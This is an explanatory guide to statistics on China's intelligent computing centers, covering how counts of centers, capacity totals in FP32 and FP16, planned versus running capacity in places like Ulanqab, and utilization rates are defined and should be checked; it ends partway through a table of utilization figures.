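# Intelligent computing centers in China: how many there are, how much computing power is planned, and how to check the figures

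## What an intelligent computing center is, and how to read a count of them

An intelligent computing center (智算中心) is a data center, or part of one, that holds mainly AI accelerators and exists to train or run AI models. An accelerator is a chip, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Huawei Ascend, that does the calculations for those models. Chinese sources count accelerators in "cards". Local governments, state telecom companies, cloud firms and private investors in China have built hundreds of these centers, most of them since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Published totals run from 60 to more than 500, and one government researcher has put the number of licensed computing centers of every kind at 7,000 or more. Much of that spread comes from people counting different things.

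Chinese statistics treat AI computing, which they call intelligent computing, as one of three kinds. *智能算力服务研究报告(2026 年)*, a report on AI computing services by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信通院), divides computing power into general, intelligent and supercomputing. An ordinary data center does general computing on CPUs, the all-purpose processors behind websites, databases and office software. A supercomputing center works on scientific problems such as drug screening, which need very precise 64-bit arithmetic. AI models can use shorter numbers, and accelerators get much of their speed from that.

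The categories of intelligent computing center and supercomputing center overlap. Seven of the top ten machines on China's 2023 supercomputer list combined CPUs with GPUs, according to 中国信通院's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), CAICT's blue book on computing power. 国家统计局, the National Bureau of Statistics, has published a description of a node of the national supercomputing network in Zhengzhou that runs tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerator cards. The node has the hardware of a very large AI center but is called a supercomputing center, so it could be counted as either.

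A standard rack is the Chinese statistical unit of data center space and equals 2.5 kilowatts of equipment. Computing speed is measured in EFLOPS (10^18 calculations per second) or PFLOPS (10^15), which Chinese project papers shorten to "P"; 1 EFLOPS is 1,000 P. FP16 and FP32 are 16-bit and 32-bit number formats. The same chip has a much higher rated speed in FP16 than in FP32, so a speed is hard to interpret without its format.

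### Who builds the centers, and who counts them

*让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), an op-ed from the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, sorts the operators into four groups. The three state telecom companies (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) have 28% of the market, public cloud firms such as Alibaba and Tencent have 25%, and specialist computing-service companies have 22%. The fourth group is platforms owned by local governments. 郭 gives no share for these platforms, but if the four groups make up the whole market, the platforms hold about a quarter.

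Local governments matter more than that quarter suggests, because they also plan and promote centers that others run. 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan from the Chongqing city government, sets a target of 100,000 P of AI computing that the city can dispatch by 2027. It also encourages companies to help build clusters of 10,000 cards at a Chongqing base in Xinjiang, far from the city. A base like this could be counted twice in a sum of provincial figures, so it is worth checking for. Private investors are also involved. TechSpot, summarizing an MIT Technology Review investigation, described a former real estate contractor who moved into AI infrastructure in 2023, and local officials who saw data centers as a way to revive growth and their own careers. 央视新闻's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026), a state television report from October, showed a center in Inner Mongolia reaching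 the delivery stage on a site of about 13 hectares. The center belongs to a group of privately led projects there.

Much of the building follows a national program, "Eastern Data, Western Computing" (东数西算), which China's state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), announced in 2021. Construction accelerated in 2022. The program puts data centers where land and electricity are cheap and has them serve the cities of the east coast. It plans ten data center clusters in eight hub regions, and the NDRC estimated the cost at up to 400 billion yuan, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. Despite the program's name, three of the hubs are in the east (Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, and the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Shenzhen). The other five are Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia, Guizhou and the Chengdu-Chongqing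 area. By the end of July 2026, the eight hubs and three newer zones that pair computing with power supply held more than 85% of the AI computing capacity built in China, 高 and 向 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*.

Most of the figures come from four public bodies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses computing centers and publishes the main series on capacity, and CAICT is its think tank. The National Data Administration oversees the hubs and publishes an annual *Digital China Development Report*. The NDRC approves and restricts projects, so its decisions affect construction more than the counts. Company research institutes, trade media and columnists also publish their own counts or repeat official ones with varying care.

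### Five things to find out about a count

智算中心 means an intelligent computing center, while 算力中心 means a computing center of any kind. English translations often lose this difference, which is large. Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 284 operating data centers in that province alone at the end of 2025. 央视网's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026) reports 26 centers under large-scale construction in one new district of Inner Mongolia, but it calls them 算力中心, so subtracting them from a national total of AI centers would be a mistake. The figure of 7,000 also covers more than AI centers. Reuters took it from a June 2025 talk by Chen Yili, CAICT's deputy chief engineer, who was referring to every computing center that MIIT had licensed.

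The next thing to check is who made the count, which can take some research because one count is often attributed to several sources. CAICT's blue book gives a count of 60 intelligent computing centers built by the end of 2023, and many people cite that as CAICT's number. The blue book credits the figure to the *Digital China Development Report*, so the 60 in both documents is a single count.

The claim that China announced more than 500 projects and finished at least 150 appears in TechSpot and in TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, which both took it from MIT Technology Review. TechRadar adds that the numbers came from "state-affiliated sources". TechSpot dates the announcements to 2023 and 2024 and calls them data center projects, while AIwire (2025) calls them "smart computing centers", another translation of 智算中心. Sixth Tone dates the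 same 500 to the months from late 2023 to early 2024. The longer period is safer to quote because more of the reports agree on it.

The date of a count is also easy to get wrong, because these reports come out late. CAICT published its blue book in January 2025, thirteen months after the date of the 60 count. By then a much higher number had been circulating for three months.

A count of intelligent computing centers usually depends most on which project stages it includes. A center is announced, put out to tender, constructed, completed and put into use, and some projects are dropped along the way. The widely quoted figure of "more than 250" combines two of these stages. The China Telecom Research Institute, the research arm of one of the three state telecom companies, released it at an industry conference in September 2024. 刘 (2024), covering the conference for the China News Service in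 *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*, reports that by June 2024 China had more than 250 intelligent computing centers "already built and under construction". People who later quote the figure tend to leave out "and under construction".

Projects at the tender stage are the hardest to convert into a number of centers. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a column on the business site Huxiu, puts the number of tendered projects for intelligent computing centers in 2024 at 458. That could be higher or lower than the number of centers, because one center can need separate tenders for the building, the servers and the network, while a private firm building with its own money may not tender in public at all. Tender data are better for following the pace of building, provided one compiler keeps to one method. *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (钛媒体, 2026), based on a trade journalist's search of procurement sites and company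 databases, reports more than 158 data center contracts worth 100 million yuan or more in the first seven months of 2026, including contracts for AI centers. Both the number of contracts and their value were over 18% higher than in the same months of 2025.

Finally, China has no minimum size that all counts use. The closest thing to an official threshold is a footnote in CAICT's blue book, which attaches "500 or more AI cards" to the count of 60. 郭 doesn't apply it and includes a class of small intelligent computing centers with fewer than 500 cards. Regulators set size limits for purposes other than counting centers. In 2026, Shanghai's industry commission ordered energy inspections of computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, equivalent to 2 megawatts of equipment (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). Reuters reported that the NDRC in 2025 barred local governments from taking part in "small-sized"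 computing projects.

The table applies these checks to the main published figures.

| Figure | Who counted | As of | What it covers | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 20, and over 20 more | CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) | 2021 | In operation; under construction | Not given with the figure |
| 60 | *Digital China Development Report*, through 中国信通院 | End of 2023 | Built, cumulative | 500 cards |
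| More than 250 | China Telecom Research Institute, through 刘 | June 2024 | Built and under construction, in one number | Not given with the figure |
| Over 500, of which at least 150 | "State-affiliated sources", through TechSpot | 2023–24; end of 2024 | Announced; completed | Not given with the figure |
| 458 | Unnamed, through 赛格大道 | 2024 | Tendered projects | Not given with the figure |
| More than 500, and nearly 400 more | National Data Administration, according to 赛格大道 | June 2026 | In use; under construction or planned | Not given with the figure |
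| At least 7,000 | MIIT licenses, through Reuters | June 2025 | Computing centers of every kind | Any size with a license |

### Why 60 and 250 do not make a growth rate

The first column's counts of 60 and 250 centers, six months apart, don't show how fast the total grew because they measure different things. The 60 were finished centers with at least 500 cards each. The 250 included centers still under construction, and that count came from a different source, which may have included smaller centers.

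A fairer comparison includes the same stages of construction at both dates. The number of finished centers roughly tripled in two years, from nearly 20 in 2021 to 60 at the end of 2023. Including centers under construction, the total grew about sixfold in two and a half years, from about 40 in 2021 to more than 250 in June 2024. The first total somewhat less than doubled each year, and the second about doubled. That is fast growth, but far less than seventeenfold. These rates are rough, since the second comparison uses counts from two different sources.

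The China News Service report does not separate finished centers from those under construction in its June 2024 count of 250. If the counts of 60 finished centers at the end of 2023 and 150 at the end of 2024 belonged to the same series, a straight line between them would give about 105 in June 2024, and more than half of the 250 would still have been under construction. The two counts are probably not quite comparable, because the 150 covers only projects announced in 2023 and 2024 and could leave out older centers. The figure of 105 is therefore a guess, though a better estimate of finished centers than 250.

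### Why 500 and 400 do not make a forecast

The figures for mid-2026 need care before they are used in calculations. 赛格大道 credits the National Data Administration with a count of more than 500 centers in use in June 2026 and nearly 400 under construction or planned. The agency's statement closest to that date, which Xinhua reported on August 29, gives national capacity and the hubs' share but no number of centers. 赛格大道 also gives a June date for a capacity total that the agency gave for the end of July, which casts doubt on the rest of the attribution. 郭 has the same figure of about 500, as centers "built" by the end of June, but credits MIIT, CAICT, the market research firm IDC and a research institute of the server maker Inspur.

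The figure of 500 has some support because two writers give it and cite different sources, though both may have drawn on the same unnamed document. The only source for "nearly 400" is a single column. Anyone quoting either number should say that 赛格大道 attributes it to the agency, and should not call it an official statistic.

赛格大道 then adds the two and arrives at "about 1,000". The sum is closer to 900, and neither total predicts how many centers China will have, because the 400 includes both sites under construction and projects that are only planned. Planned projects can be canceled. Reuters counted more than 100 cancellations of data center projects in the 18 months to July 2025, against 11 in all of 2023. By then the NDRC had tightened its review of projects planned after March 20, 2025, and one of Reuters' sources said the agency intended to require a purchase agreement for the computing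 power before approving a project. Projects can also stall after construction starts. At the beginning of 2026, work stopped completely on a center in Guangzhou after the company behind it, 农尚环境, ran out of money.

The figure of 400 also comes without a completion date. 郭 says that centers usually take two to three years to build and that the record for a prefabricated center is nine months. Some of the 400 could have opened by the end of 2026, and others might not open until 2029. By then, owners may have closed or merged some of the 500.

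At least 150 of the 500 projects announced in the earlier boom, or 30%, had been finished when they were counted, but many of the other 350 had had a year or less to be built. The final completion rate for the 500 must therefore be at least 30% and could be far higher, so multiplying 400 by 0.3 would not give a meaningful estimate here.

### What a plain count hides

A count gives every center the same weight, although their sizes differ by a factor of hundreds. The column 赛格大道 mentions an AI vision computing center in Kazuo, a rural county in Liaoning, and a 1.5 billion yuan center that Dong'e county in Shandong once planned. It also mentions a 5.1 billion yuan project in Qingyang, the Gansu hub. That project broke ground in July 2026 with 8,860 racks in its first phase, laid out for 100,000 cards. The statistics bureau's page lists its planned speed as 108,000 P, slightly more than the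 2027 target for the whole of Chongqing. The project counts as one center in a national tally, but it would take 200 centers at CAICT's threshold of 500 cards to match its planned number of cards.

For this reason, the number of very large centers is often more useful than the total number of centers. The usual threshold is the 10,000-card cluster (万卡集群), which 刘 defines as a high-performance system with 10,000 or more accelerator cards. Developers of the largest AI models want clusters of that size because training spreads one job over thousands of cards. Twenty separate centers with 500 cards each are a poor substitute. The China Telecom Research Institute found "a dozen or so" centers with such clusters in mid-2024. *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (赵, 2026) reports that the National Data Administration counted 42 clusters at the end of 2025. *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing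 capacity by 2030* (TechNode, 2026) gives a figure of 52 for June 2026.

This series is more consistent than the counts of all centers because everyone uses the same threshold and nobody adds in planned projects. One small inconsistency is that the 42 are clusters, while the 52 are "facilities" with more than 10,000 accelerators each. A facility can hold two clusters, or it can have enough accelerators for one without connecting them together. An increase of ten in six months, give or take a few, is a fair reading.

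These 52 centers are about a tenth of the 500 in use, and together they hold at least 520,000 cards. If the other 450 or so had 500 cards each, they would hold 225,000, less than half as many. Mid-sized centers are actually bigger than that (郭 lists a class with thousands of cards), so the exact split is unknown, but a few dozen sites clearly hold a large share of the cards. That share will probably grow, because MIIT's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for more clusters of 10,000 cards and some of 100,000 or more.

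A count of centers also misses AI hardware installed elsewhere. CAICT's blue book reports 60 centers, along with shipments of more than 1.14 million AI servers in China over the six years to 2023. If all those servers had gone into the 60 centers, the average center would have held about 19,000 of them, and at least as many cards, since a server holds at least one card and often eight. Yet half a year later only a dozen or so centers had a cluster of even 10,000 cards. Some of the older servers will have gone out of service, but most of the rest must have been in places that the count left out, such as the general data centers of cloud companies and the server rooms of universities and firms. For example, Alibaba has put more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu accelerators into its public cloud, according to 赛格大道, and a national total of intelligent computing centers does not show whether it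 includes the buildings that house them.

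## How to read a capacity figure, from plan to running machines

Unlike a plain count, a capacity figure gives a large center more weight than a small one. Intelligent computing capacity, the figure that MIIT and the National Data Administration publish, is the combined rated speed of the AI accelerators installed in China. A chip's rated speed is its maximum speed according to its maker. It helps to know which number format a figure uses, which machines it includes, and whether those machines are running or only planned, because any of these can change the total severalfold.

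### Number format: the jump from 90 to 748

In June 2024, China had 76 EFLOPS of AI computing out of 246 EFLOPS of all kinds, as 刘 reported from that year's national computing conference. By the end of the year, MIIT's figures were 90 out of 280 EFLOPS, according to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). The next figure, 748 EFLOPS of AI computing in March 2025, comes from People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). At face value, AI capacity grew eightfold in three months, then 5% in the next three, to the 788 EFLOPS in 环球网's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025).

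A switch from FP32 to FP16 explains the jump much better than construction in a single quarter, since the number of standard racks in use in March 2025 was only 18.5% higher than in 2024. CAICT's blue book labels MIIT's total of 230 EFLOPS for the end of 2023 as FP32, and the later totals of 246 and 280 follow smoothly from it. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) gives MIIT's total for June 2026 as 2,185 EFLOPS in FP16, up 177% in a year. That growth rate implies a total of 789 for June 2025, so the 788 must also be in FP16, and 748 is too close to 788 to be in another format. This is a fairly safe inference, but still an inference, because the reports from 2024 and early 2025 don't state the format.

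Accelerators get their high FP16 speeds from special circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI models. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 19.5 trillion calculations per second in FP32 and 312 trillion in FP16, a ratio of 16. It rates the H20, which it designed for China under US export controls, at 44 trillion and 148 trillion, a ratio of 3.4. A national stock with many kinds of chip could easily average about 8, the ratio between 748 and 90. But because the ratio differs so much between chips, no single factor converts every FP32 total into FP16.

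The switch has led to an easily spotted mistake, mixing figures in the two formats. People's Posts and Telecommunications News says the 748 EFLOPS made up 35% of the country's total computing power. That would put the total at about 2,140 EFLOPS, but it had been 280 three months earlier. The 35% was probably calculated in the old format, since 35% of a total near 300 is about 105 EFLOPS, a believable increase from 90. When an AI capacity in the high hundreds of EFLOPS appears with a share of about a third, the capacity is likely in FP16 and the share based on FP32.

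Regional figures need the same check. Inner Mongolia had 94,000 P (94 EFLOPS) of computing power at the end of 2024, according to 内蒙古新闻网's *云起乌兰察布，乘势！* (2026). That is slightly more than MIIT's figure for AI computing in the whole country on the same date, so the region was almost certainly using FP16 already. Some figures fit neither format. The eight national hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS in March 2025, of which 80.8% was AI computing, according to the National Data Administration. That is about 174 EFLOPS of AI computing, nearly twice the national figure in the old format and less than a quarter of the figure in the new one, so it would be unwise to use it to calculate the hubs' share of national capacity.

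The table puts the series together. The latest MIIT figure is from 新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026).

| As of | AI capacity, EFLOPS | Source | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 76 | 刘 | FP32, inferred |
| End of 2024 | 90 | MIIT, through China Daily | FP32, inferred |
| March 2025 | 748 | MIIT, through People's Posts and Telecommunications News | FP16, inferred |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT, through 环球网 | FP16, inferred |
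| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration, through 赵 | FP16, stated |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT, through 周 and 唐 | FP16, stated |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | National Data Administration, through 高 and 向 | FP16, stated |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT, through 新华网 | FP16, inferred |

Chen Zhi of the chip company Moore Threads, quoted in the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), said that the 8-bit format FP8 doubles computing efficiency again. If the official totals switched to FP8, the reported capacity could double without any new machines.

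### Scope: facilities or equipment

Two totals in the same number format can still cover different machines. CAICT's blue book gives two for the end of 2023, 230 EFLOPS and 435 EFLOPS, both in FP32. The 230 comes from MIIT and covers computing facilities, meaning data centers, intelligent computing centers and supercomputing centers. CAICT estimated the 435 from equipment sales. It multiplied the number of servers shipped in China each year by the average speed of that year's servers, and added up the last six years. It did the same for AI servers and took supercomputers from published rankings. This method includes servers in small company server rooms and servers that haven't been installed yet. It stops counting every server after six years, even if the server still works.

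The two totals differ mainly in AI computing, for which one method gives almost four times as much as the other. Their figures for ordinary computing are similar. The 435 EFLOPS total consists of 289 for AI servers, 140 for ordinary servers and 5 for supercomputers. MIIT's total half a year later consisted of 76 for AI and 170 for everything else.

Some of those AI servers must have been outside the facilities that MIIT counts. The conversion to FP32 probably also explains some of the gap. CAICT's 289 EFLOPS came from 1.14 million AI servers, or about 254 trillion calculations per second each. A server with eight A100 chips, a top machine for most of that period, is rated at only 156 trillion in FP32. The average AI server in China cannot have been faster than that, so CAICT must have used a conversion factor that produced much higher speeds than the chips' FP32 ratings. The blue book does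 not give the factor.

IDC and Inspur also start from sales, but they keep their figures in FP16. *中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2025) combines IDC's data on sales of accelerated servers with the FP16 speeds of the cards to get 416.7 EFLOPS for 2023 and 725.3 for 2024. The 2024 figure is close to MIIT's 748 for March 2025, which further supports reading the 748 as FP16. IDC and Inspur measure general computing in 64-bit arithmetic, so adding that series to the FP16 one would be meaningless.

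IDC's forecasts change a lot between editions. Its forecast for 2026 rose 76%, from 1,460.3 EFLOPS in the 2025 edition to 2,576.5 in the 2026 edition, according to 中国科学报's *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布* (2026). Even the higher figure may be too low, because MIIT's total had already passed it by the end of September. In 2023 IDC's total, based on equipment sales, was much larger than MIIT's, based on facilities, but MIIT's is now slightly larger. IDC's sales data may miss machines that cloud companies have made for themselves, or operators may overstate their machines' speeds, but the published methods don't show whether either explanation is right.

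The National Data Administration uses its own scope for its total, which was 2,450 EFLOPS in July 2026. 高 and 向 reported that 1,450 of those were on the national monitoring platform. The other 1,000 must have been counted another way, presumably from reports by operators or local governments. MIIT is also building an automatic monitoring system.

Growth rates should come from one agency's figures. Combining MIIT's totals for June and September with the National Data Administration's total for July gives growth of 12% in the first month and 6% over the next two. This apparent slowdown is more likely to come from the National Data Administration counting slightly more machines than from construction suddenly slowing. Similarly, MIIT's growth rate of 146% implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025, so the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 three months later would mean a rise of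 51% in a quarter. Some of that rise may come from the change of agency.

### Stage: from contract to running machines in Ulanqab

Planned capacity has been announced or contracted for but is not yet running. Operating capacity is installed and switched on, whether or not anyone uses it. The gap between them is very large in Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city 240 kilometers from Beijing. By mid-November 2026, it had signed contracts for 109 computing center projects with more than 7 million racks and more than 25 gigawatts (GW) of IT load, the power the computing equipment itself can draw. It had 220,000 P running, according to Xinhua's *风光蓄势 绿算潮起* (2026).

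Two campuses in the city give a rough conversion between gigawatts and P. The energy company Envision has designed its campus for 1 million P and 2 GW. In *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), the research group Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate that another campus has 221 megawatts of running equipment, with as much computing power as 123,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each rated at about 1 P in FP16. Both campuses come to about half a million P per gigawatt. At that rate, the 220,000 P would need less than half a gigawatt. Older chips need more power for the same speed, and ordinary servers need some too, but even if the total were three times as high, the city would be running only about 5% of the power it has contracted.

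Contracts have also grown faster than operating capacity. *绿能澎湃、算力奔腾，乌兰察布凭什么？* (安, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the city had 89 projects, 5 million contracted racks and 172,000 P of operating capacity. By mid-October it had more than 7 million contracted racks and 190,000 P, according to *内蒙古乌兰察布：绿色算力成为核心竞争力* (张, 2026). Contracted racks had risen by 40% in four months and operating capacity by 10%. That same week, 内蒙古新闻网 still reported "over 5 million" contracted racks, probably an old number. The rack count doesn't match the gigawatt figure either. Seven million standard racks at 2.5 kilowatts each would draw 17.5 GW, so the 7 million probably includes larger-than-standard racks.

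Construction comes between contract and operation, and in Ulanqab it can be short. 金融界's *乌兰察布AI基建有多疯狂* (2026) describes 22 projects under construction at once in one development zone, with nearly 30,000 workers. Customers used to accept 12 months for construction, but some now ask for two or three, because expensive chips sit idle until the building is ready. One project manager cited a penalty of 500,000 yuan per day of delay. When construction is this fast, the number of active construction sites is a better guide to next year's capacity than the number of contracts.

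A campus described as "completed" may be only partly in operation. Envision announced in August 2026 that its campus, designed for 1 million P, was complete, according to China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026). But 张 reports that only the first phase had gone into operation. The whole city added about 18,000 P between June and mid-October, so unless other operators shut machines down, Envision can't have switched on more than a few percent of its design capacity by then.

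Satellite estimates are a useful but imperfect check on local figures. By Epoch AI's estimate, the campus alone would account for more than half of the city's 220,000 P, and Huawei, Alibaba and others also run data centers in the city. The city's figure may be out of date, or Epoch AI's estimate may be too high. Either error would be small compared with the gap between contracts and running machines. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027.

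Ulanqab's target is much smaller than its contracts. Its mayor, Liu Haiquan, told Xinhua that the city aims to pass 1 million P during the 2026–2030 plan period. At half a million P per gigawatt, the city's contracts add up to about 12.5 million P. Envision's campus alone would supply the 1 million P if it reached its design capacity.

### Other signs of planned capacity

Contract values are even harder to convert into computing power. At a conference in Hohhot on August 22, 2026, companies signed 13 projects worth 136.1 billion yuan, according to 内蒙古新闻网's *算力规模全国第一后* (2026). The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports 12 projects worth 186.46 billion yuan for what appears to be the same event. The 13 projects include chip testing and equipment manufacturing, so some of the 136.1 billion yuan will not buy computing capacity.

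A project launch can be just as unclear. Quartz (2026) reported that Alibaba and China Telecom launched a data center with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips in Shaoguan, a data center city in Guangdong. That chip count can be used to estimate capacity. Newsgd's *Shaoguan launches multiple data infrastructure projects* covers other launches in the city, including a service platform, a storage center and a platform for sharing data privately, none of which necessarily adds an accelerator.

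The totals that MIIT and the National Data Administration announced between July and October 2026 are for existing capacity, and the announcements included no national total for planned capacity. Adding up local announcements would not produce a reliable one, because some capacity could be counted twice and some projects will never open. For example, China Mobile has more than 7 GW of AI data centers under contract, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), and some of that could also appear in the totals of the cities where it builds. Reuters' tally of cancellations can't be used to adjust a total in gigawatts, because it counts projects rather than capacity.

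### The targets for 2025 and 2030

Official targets are also planned capacity, and the change of format affects them too. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued with five other bodies, called for more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with AI computing making up 35%. That is about 105 EFLOPS of AI computing, and it must be in FP32, because the country's total was already 230 EFLOPS in that format at the end of 2023. China probably reached about twice this target, since the 1,590 EFLOPS of December 2025 is in FP16, which is roughly 200 in FP32 at the early-2025 ratio of about 8. Comparing 1,590 directly with 105 would wrongly suggest that China reached fifteen times its target.

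MIIT's new plan calls for 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, up from 2,592 in September 2026. To reach that target, China would need to add about 1,700 EFLOPS a year, slightly more than the 1,540 or so it added in the year to September 2026. The growth rate would still fall, from 146% over that year to about 37% a year, because the starting total is larger. IDC and Inspur expect slightly more than the target, 10,524 EFLOPS in 2030.

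China Daily doesn't state a number format for the 9,800 target, but it gives the figure next to MIIT's 2,185 for June, which suggests the target is in FP16. If it were in FP8, it would equal about half as much in FP16 terms, and growth of 16% a year would be enough to reach it.

At the rate of the two campuses, Ulanqab's contracts come to about 12,500 EFLOPS, which is more than the national target even when the target is expressed in FP16. If China only just meets that target, much of the capacity contracted in Ulanqab will not be running by 2030.

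## How to tell how much of the capacity is used

An operating center can still have idle capacity. Published figures for how much of China's capacity is in use range from about 20% to 71.4%. Most of them measure how many racks have equipment in them, how many hours the accelerators run, or how much of their computing power is used while they run.

### Racks, hours and load

The rack occupancy rate (上架率) is the share of available racks that have equipment in them, even if nobody uses that equipment. 周 and 唐 reported that MIIT put the rate at 71.4% in June 2026 for computing facilities of every kind. On the same day, Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) called this figure an "overall utilization rate", which could easily lead English readers to conclude that China's computers are busy 71% of the time.

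Occupancy also falls when a company opens racks faster than it fills them, even if it keeps every customer. *警惕算力泡沫*, a Huxiu column by 科技四少 (2026), reports that the data center company 光环新网 opened a record 26,000 racks in 2025 and had an occupancy of only about 60%.

Card-hours are a closer measure of actual use. A card-hour is one accelerator available or used for one hour. CAICT's figures for 2025 are about 3.8 billion card-hours supplied and 1.4 billion used, or 36.8% of the supply. The columns 科技四少 and 赛格大道 both quote these figures without naming the CAICT publication. The figures may come from CAICT's April 2026 report on AI computing services, which SMM's *CAICT Releases Report on Intelligent Computing Power Services* (2026) describes as drawing on extensive surveys. Because the link is unconfirmed, it is safer to cite the columns.

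郭 calls the 36.8% the national utilization rate, and so does 经济日报's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper. The figure almost certainly covers only part of the country's accelerators. One card available all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours is the supply of about 434,000 cards. China's accelerator market was more than 2.7 million cards in 2024 alone, according to IDC data in 中国信通院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), an earlier CAICT report. The 434,000 cards could also supply the official capacity total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 only if each were almost twice as fast as an Nvidia H100.

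CAICT may have counted only the cards that operators rent out, which would exclude much of what the big internet companies run for themselves. Either way, 63% of the national 2,185 EFLOPS would not be a sound estimate of idle capacity.

GPU utilization is the average load on accelerators as a share of their capacity. Inspur's AI research institute estimates it at about 30% for China's intelligent computing centers, a figure that columns and news sites repeat without giving its method. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud gave a similar figure, below 30%, at a conference in Shanghai in 2026. According to 科技四少, he said that accelerators run on average at 60% of their rated speed and are half loaded, which gives 30%. Tencent Cloud attributes some of the loss to networks, because losing 0.1% of data packets can halve the efficiency of a training job spread over thousands of accelerators. It also points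 to fragmented memory that keeps new tasks out, and to short idle gaps while a model is answering users.

A realistic maximum for this measure is well below 100%. CAICT found that 40–50% of rated speed is a good result for a training run, and that only a few operators have passed 50%, under special conditions. Utilization could therefore be 45% at a cluster that trains models day and night. An average of 30% is about two-thirds of that, so 科技四少 exaggerates in writing that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power go to idle capacity.

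An operator could also have every card rented out and still have very low GPU utilization, if its customers barely use the cards. In *从一度电到“一度算力”* (王 and 杨, 2026), Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud company 九章云极, says that most customers other than developers of foundation models rarely get above 20% GPU use in a single application. He compares this to renting a car for a month and driving it for two or three days. The low figure helps his sales pitch, because his company charges by the amount of computing used instead of by time.

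### Why the three figures should not be multiplied

Multiplying 71.4%, 36.8% and 30% gives about 8%, but this is not the share of China's AI computing that does useful work. CAICT's card-hours cover only existing cards, so applying the occupancy rate to them would deduct empty racks that were never counted. The 30% probably already reflects idle time, as Zhang's figure does through its load factor, so multiplying it by 36.8% would deduct idle hours twice. The 71.4% also includes ordinary data centers, which the other two figures leave out.

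Usage rates can be multiplied when they come from the same site and each is measured only on the share of capacity counted by the one before. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) cites a *Science and Technology Daily* report on a center in western China on the scale of 1,000 cards. Fewer than half of its racks had equipment, and the installed servers ran at less than 30% utilization. The center was therefore using less than 15% of the computing power it could have delivered with full racks and fully used servers.

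The center cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. If 1,000 cards was the total planned for when the racks were full, the center had the equivalent of fewer than 150 fully used cards, each costing over 200,000 yuan a year, or about 23 yuan an hour. 九章云极 charges 18 yuan for an hour of computing at the rated speed of an Nvidia A100, so the center would have lost money even at that price. If all 1,000 cards were already installed, the cost would be at least 11 yuan an hour. Several articles describe this center without naming it, so it helps to check that two examples of idle capacity aren't both this one.

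The 36.8% is hard to compare with vacancy rates in other countries. 郭 sets it beside an expected rate of 1% for North American data centers, but vacancy usually means the share of rentable space that has no tenant, so a tenant can leave its chips idle all year without changing the rate. The closest Chinese figure is the 28.6% of racks that have no equipment. Even that is only a rough match, because a rack that someone has rented but not filled counts as empty in the Chinese figure but as rented in the American one. The gap between 28.6% and 1% is still large and suggests that China has more spare room. A comparison with the 36.8% would need card-hour data from American operators.

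### Where "80% idle" and "20 to 30%" come from

MIT Technology Review published the best-known claim of idle capacity in March 2025, crediting two Chinese technology outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) reports the claim that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. That figure is an upper limit and covers only newly built resources, and a center that has just opened will often have few customers. The claim is also old, and China's AI capacity has more than tripled since then.

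JPMorgan's 2026 report *Beyond the Benchmarks* cited an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centers might be idle. This may be a looser wording of the 2025 claim, but 观察者网, which discusses the report, doesn't trace the estimate any further. It objects that the 80% mixes ordinary hosting, cloud and supercomputing facilities with AI centers. The objection is fair, and MIIT's occupancy rate is another reason to doubt the estimate. If 80% of data centers were idle while 71.4% of racks held equipment, the idle ones would have to be very small or full of unused servers. 观察者网 does accept that many new local AI centers have low utilization.

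The 20–30% range comes from four unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters in July 2025. Reuters did not report which kind of utilization they meant. 科技四少 gives the same range for racks, and *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, gives it for western data centers that "sit empty". Neither names a source for the range in the text, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

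| Figure | Source | What it measures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | MIIT, through 周 and 唐 | Racks with equipment | All computing facilities, June 2026 |
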